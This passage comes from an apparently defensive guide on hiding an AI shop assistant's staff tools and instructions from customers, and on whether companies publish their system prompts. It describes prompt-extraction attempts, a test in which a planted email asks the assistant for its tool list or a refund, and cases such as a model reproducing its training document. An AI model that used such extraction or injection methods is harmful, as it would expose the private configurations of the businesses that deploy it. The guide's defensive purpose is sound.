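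These results suggest that aliases are fairly safe when the descriptions are detailed and distinct, but a developer should test the specific model, since Gemma lost 20 points while Qwen lost none. However, a detailed description also reveals the tool's purpose. The shop could shorten "finds accounts that belong to the same person by comparing payment cards, addresses and devices" to "checks an account", but the model would then be less likely to call the tool when an employee suspects a duplicate.

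It is unclear how much accuracy a developer loses by shortening tool descriptions for secrecy, because the available studies measure other changes. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use a tool up to ten times as often as the same tool with its original description. Wording therefore matters a great deal when tools compete, but the edits weren't meant to hide anything. Anthropic gives "Execute order query" as an example of a poor description, because a search for a tool that finds a customer's orders may miss it.

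An alias is worth using only where a tool's name reveals something, such as the supplier of the shop's fraud software. Removing unnecessary details from tool descriptions has fewer drawbacks, because the model can use the tools without being told which database holds the orders, who supplies it, or that refunds under £25 need no return.

### Errors, traces and refusal instructions

The harness should catch a tool's raw error, store it in a log that only staff can read, and give the model a cleaned version. The cleaned version should be more specific than "something went wrong", because the MCP specification recommends passing tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its call and try again. If a customer leaves out a digit, the cleaned error should include the rule that order numbers have five digits, but not the function's name or the database server's address. No one seems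 to have measured how much accuracy a model loses when a developer cleans tool errors this way.

*Traces*, the records of a model's intermediate steps, need the same care. The shop's server should send the browser only the final answer and perhaps a fixed progress message such as "Looking up your order". Customers lose little without the traces, but programmers need them to supervise a coding agent.

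Refusal instructions are the weakest of these measures, but they take almost no effort to add. *LLM Tool Usage Exposure*, an entry in the security company Invicti's list of weaknesses, suggests telling the model to describe its features only in general terms. In the rebuilt GPTs discussed earlier, a similar instruction blocked most, but not all, direct requests for details of tools and files. That is good enough for the four customer tools, where a failure reveals only that the order search is named `find_order`, but not for account linking, which the instruction mustn't mention anyway.

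Invicti also suggests detecting and blocking messages that contain phrases such as "what can you do". This would block an ordinary customer question and stop the assistant from giving the general answer that Invicti's own instruction allows.

### Sorting the tools

Before choosing measures, the shop has to decide what customers may know about each tool, which is a separate question from who may use it. For example, customers can't cancel orders through the assistant, but it helps them to know that staff can.

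| Group | What customers may learn | The shop's tools |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everything, including the name and parameters | `track_parcel`, if the courier already publishes its definition |
| Describable | What it does, in ordinary words | Find an order, start a return, request a refund, approve a refund, cancel an order, change a delivery address, apply a discount |
| Restricted | Nothing | Link accounts, flag suspected fraud, show a customer's history, add notes to an account |

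The filter still removes all eight staff tools from a customer's session, including the ones that can be described. The shop can mention what those describable tools do in the system prompt without including their definitions. If a tool seems to belong in the restricted group only because customers could misuse it, the permission check needs fixing, and hiding the tool does not replace that fix.

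The shop then writes the answer that the assistant should give when a customer asks what it can do:

> I can find an order, track a parcel, start a return or request a refund. Our staff can also cancel an order or change a delivery address.

The assistant also needs an answer for everything else, such as "I can't do that in this chat, but our staff may be able to help." It should give the same answer about gift wrapping as about linked accounts. The wording should cover only what the assistant can do in the chat. A model that has never received `link_accounts` might otherwise give the confident but false answer that the shop doesn't link accounts. The assistant should refer questions about how the shop uses personal data to the shop's privacy notice or to a person.

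### Testing each route

A single test can't cover the whole design, because a tool list can leak through a route outside the chat. The shop should test each route in the table from an ordinary customer's account, except where noted.

| Route | What to try | Result to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input | Assemble a customer's full input, search it for staff tool names and read it for descriptions | No restricted ability appears |
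| Chat | Ask directly, indirectly and over several turns | Only the permitted descriptions appear |
| Planted text | In an employee's session, open an email that asks for the tool list or a refund | Nothing leaves the shop, and no refund goes through without confirmation |
| Errors | Enter malformed order numbers, then switch off a test database | The reply contains no tool, field or server names |
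| Browser | Read the network traffic during a chat | Only the visible text arrives |
| Tool server | Request the list without a login, then as an employee, then as a customer | Refusal, twelve tools, four tools |
| Permission check | Call `approve_refund` and an invented tool directly, without the model | Both calls fail with the same error |

The order of requests to the tool server matters, because a customer's request straight after an employee's can expose a shared cache. If the courier runs `track_parcel` on its own server, the shop should test that server separately.

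*Your Planner Knows About Tools Your User Can't Call* recommends testing the chat with indirect questions that make sense only if a tool exists, such as how to cancel a refund the user has just issued. It scores the replies by searching them for the names of hidden tools and parameters, and uses a second model to catch paraphrases. The post says most agents fail 15% to 40% of these questions at first, but it gives no data. An automated test such as Promptfoo's can generate more questions if its settings state which abilities the assistant mustn't disclose.

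Finding nothing about account linking in the model's input is stronger evidence than finding nothing in test chats. If 100 independent test conversations reveal nothing, the true disclosure rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), which would mean many disclosures over thousands of chats a month. But if the assembled input contains nothing about account linking, the model has no description of it to disclose in that chat. The shop should therefore check the input first, then use test chats to find what that check missed, such as a tool result that mentions linked accounts.

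The shop should repeat the tests whenever it changes a tool, a role or the system prompt. The courier can also change the definition of `track_parcel` without asking, so the harness should compare each new version with the last one the shop approved and hold back any change until someone has read it.

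## Publishing the configuration instead of hiding it

The shop could publish parts of its configuration, such as its rules about tone, and then it wouldn't need to test whether those parts leak. Some AI companies publish the instructions for their own products but often leave out the tool definitions.

### What publication makes possible

When a company publishes its prompt, users can check which rules shaped an answer. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes instructions about over-the-counter medicine for children. If a parent gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude should ask for both. If web search is available, Claude should look up the product's label. If it isn't, Claude should refer the parent to the label, a pharmacist or the child's doctor rather than give a dose from memory. A parent who isn't given a dose can read the prompt and see that Anthropic chose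 this. WhatsApp's support chatbot had instructions not to recommend a data protection authority, but users couldn't find this out until the company exposed the instructions by mistake.

Outsiders can also compare versions of published prompts. Anthropic published one prompt for Opus 5 on 30 October 2026 and another on 9 November. The October prompt describes another model, Claude Fable 5.1, as having extra safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and research on language models. The November prompt describes its successor, Fable 5.2, and mentions only biology and cybersecurity. A reader who compares the two can't tell whether Anthropic dropped a safety measure or only changed the description, but knows to ask. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, partly automated such comparisons by having Claude Code turn Anthropic's published prompts into a version history. He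 then picked out the changes between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 (Willison, 2026).

A published prompt also helps a company refute a fake one. If someone posts an invented prompt in which the shop tells its assistant to refuse valid refunds, the shop can point to the real text. Readers still have to trust that the assistant runs on the published version. An extraction attack can provide a rough check. For example, the Grok prompt that JustAsk extracted closely matched the one xAI had published. But similarity scores are too coarse to show that a company left out one line.

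### What companies publish

Anthropic began publishing the prompts for its Claude apps in 2024, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that for current models the company publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search on use other, unpublished versions. The published updates also don't apply to the API, through which developers such as the shop's would use Claude.

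The tool definitions are missing too. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) names six features that users can turn on and off, including web search and code execution, but does not include the description or parameters of any tool. Users therefore learn roughly what Claude can do but not what Anthropic tells it about each tool. To learn more, they have to ask the model, which may refuse or invent an answer.

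xAI started publishing Grok's prompts after an incident in May 2025. Someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation and got around the company's review process, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. xAI then put its prompts on GitHub. Neowin calls this a first for a frontier AI company, although Anthropic had started the year before. Someone speaking for xAI, in a statement reproduced by Willison, later said that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do."

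A second incident, in July 2025, showed that a published prompt can differ from the one in use. Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI partly blamed a line in the system prompt telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison found that this line didn't appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Readers of the public copy could tell that the line was missing only because xAI had quoted it.

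Even an up-to-date copy may differ from what the model receives. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org* describes the published files as Jinja2 templates, which software partly fills in each time it runs. Anthropic's published prompts also contain a placeholder for the current date and time. A missing date is harmless, but a placeholder could stand for a whole block of instructions.

Open-source command-line assistants such as Gemini CLI and Codex CLI disclose more, because anyone can read their code. The code includes the instructions, and it must also contain or build the tool definitions it sends to the model. This is probably the most complete form of publication available, and it is less likely to go out of date because the published code is the code that runs. However, it doesn't show text that the model's provider adds on its own servers.

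OpenAI publishes general rules instead of the prompts for ChatGPT. Its Model Spec describes how its models should behave and which instructions take priority. The spec has a small set of rules that neither users nor developers can override and a larger set of defaults, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) promises further transparency when it significantly changes its models' behaviour, for instance through system messages. But when OpenAI changed a system prompt in January 2026, it said in its *Model Release Notes* only that GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality would become more conversational and better at adapting its tone. Users can learn the purpose of the change from that entry but can't check the prompt's wording.

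The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found no transparency about system prompts at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and no disclosure for the services that Meta and DeepSeek host themselves. People who want to know about these prompts have to rely on less certain material. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, describes the Model Spec as OpenAI's main document about system instructions, then refers readers to a long list of third-party and possibly leaked information.

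A published system prompt also omits the rules a model learned in training. In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Willison describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that wasn't in the system prompt. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, and published the full version as Claude's constitution in January 2026. At more than 35,000 tokens, it is over ten times as long as the published prompt for Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document is the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic's other guidance should be consistent with it. The case also supports the earlier objection to JustAsk's results, since it shows that someone looking for hidden instructions may get text from the model's training.

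### Reasons to keep instructions private

A company with a valuable prompt has the most obvious reason to keep it secret. If the maker of the writing coach published its instructions, a competitor could copy all of them in a minute. Extracting them would take some effort and might recover only part of the text, as it did for most of the agents that Li and colleagues attacked. So even imperfect secrecy can preserve some of a prompt's value. OpenAI gives competitive reasons, among others, for hiding its models' chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer, and a company could defend a confidential prompt in the same way.

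Publishing a rule can also help people get around it. Anthropic instructs Fable 5.1, when it refuses something for child-safety reasons, to state the principle but not which cues led to the refusal or where the limit lies, because explaining the limit teaches people how to rephrase a request. The shop would have the same problem if it published that it flags accounts claiming more than three refunds a month, because fraudsters who read this will stop at three.

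This argument doesn't apply to permission rules that the shop's code enforces, such as the one that only staff may approve refunds. Before publishing a rule, the shop should ask whether it would still work if the people it restricts had read it. Anthropic appears to make a similar distinction in its published prompts. They name the warnings that automatic classifiers can trigger to Claude about matters such as cybersecurity, but they don't explain what activates the classifiers.

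Confidentiality between businesses is a third reason. A law firm's assistant might have a client's name in its prompt, and the shop's might mention a discount that starts next month. The company that supplies the model shouldn't publish either. OpenAI encourages developers who use its API to follow its transparency principles but doesn't require it, saying this may not make sense in all cases. It adds that users can always get a transparent experience in OpenAI's own products. That is little help to someone whose parcel is late, because ChatGPT can't look up the shop's orders. Also, only some of the text is confidential, so the law firm could remove the client's name and publish the rest.

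The shop may not know its assistant's full configuration either. OpenAI may add system messages to a developer's input, and the developer may not know what they contain or that they exist. If the shop uses an OpenAI model, it can publish its own instructions but can't promise they are the only ones.

### Declining to answer and denying

A company can have good reasons to keep its assistant's instructions private, but it doesn't need to have the assistant lie about them. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant whether it has hidden instructions. Answering "Yes, but I can't share them" keeps the wording as private as answering "No, I just try to be helpful", without leaving the customer with a false belief. The customer also learns that the shop has influenced what the assistant says, and can ask a person if something seems wrong.

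An assistant can also leave something out without saying so, which is harder to notice. WhatsApp's instructions about data protection authorities worked this way. The chatbot didn't have to deny that such authorities exist, but a user with a privacy complaint might never have learned that they could contact one. Silent omission can do as much harm as a false denial when the user needs the missing information to act, though it matters much less when the omitted information is, for example, a rule about jokes.

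In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant to be explicit when it can't carry out an instruction, subject to the exceptions in a section on privileged information. OpenAI also explains there that a system or developer message lists the available tools, so a rule that keeps those messages confidential would cover the tool list too, even if it doesn't mention tools.

OpenAI has since updated the document in December 2025 and again in August 2026, according to its release notes. The August update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The notes don't cover what the assistant should do if a developer wants one of its capabilities kept secret. An earlier update, in September 2025, clarified the confidentiality of system and developer messages in two parts, "Stay in bounds" and "Seek the truth together", which suggests that OpenAI treats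 a confidential prompt as a matter of truthfulness as well as of limits.

Anthropic's published prompt for Opus 5 includes a related rule. Anthropic suspended access to two models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The prompt instructs Claude to confirm this if asked, and not to deny the suspension. Although the suspension was a public event and not a secret, the shop could apply the same rule to its instructions by letting the assistant withhold their content but never deny that they exist.

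### Whether extraction counts as a security flaw

Many companies run *bug bounties*, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, and the rules show what each company counts as a flaw. In its October 2023 criteria for AI products, Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt extraction only if the extracted prompt contained sensitive information. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* later repeated this condition. Their entries on prompt attacks didn't mention tool-list disclosure but did cover prompt injections into tools whose responses were used to make decisions affecting victims.

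Google introduced a separate reward programme for AI in October 2025. Staff acknowledged that the scope of its AI rewards hadn't always been clear, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new programme has eight categories, and the most serious covers attacks that change a victim's account or data. SecurityWeek reports a top reward of $20,000 for such attacks on flagship products and $15,000 for extracting sensitive data. Because these rewards depend on harm to a victim, someone who extracts a prompt with no secrets in it or a list of harmless tools would presumably earn nothing.

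The shop could write a similar rule. It might pay for reports of customer sessions that reveal account linking or refunds that a customer manages to approve, but not for a copy of the tone rules. If it published those rules first, it also wouldn't have to answer reports about them.

### What the shop could publish

Publishing the prompt does the shop little harm once it has removed the refund limit and the password. The table covers the rest of the prompt and the refund limit in the software.

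| Part | Publish it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rules about tone | Yes | A competitor could write similar ones in minutes |
| The rule that only staff approve refunds | Yes | The code enforces it whoever knows about it |
| Definitions of the order, return and refund-request tools | Yes, without supplier names or other internal details | Customers are entitled to use these tools |
| Definition of `track_parcel` | If the courier agrees | The courier wrote it and can change it |
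| The £25 refund limit | No | Customers could claim on small orders until they reached the yearly cap |
| Account linking and fraud flags | Not in detail | A fraudster could use a different card or address |
| Text added by the model's provider | The shop can't | It may not know the wording |

The shop may not be allowed to keep account linking completely secret, because data protection law generally requires companies to tell people how they use their personal data. It might have to say in its privacy notice that it compares accounts to prevent fraud, though it could keep the method private. The assistant could then give customers the same one-sentence explanation.

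The public page should make clear that it is incomplete, as Anthropic's does. A sentence such as "Staff use additional tools that we don't list here" reveals very little, since most customers would expect it. The shop should also generate the page from the same files that the harness loads, so that changes to the prompt appear on the page automatically. Mistakes would appear automatically too, so someone should read each change before it goes live.

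The writing coach's maker would lose too much by publishing everything, but it could publish the rules that affect customers most. These might include what the coach refuses to help with, whether it favours a particular style, and whether it recommends the company's other products. Customers could then judge its advice better, while the detailed instructions for giving feedback stayed private.
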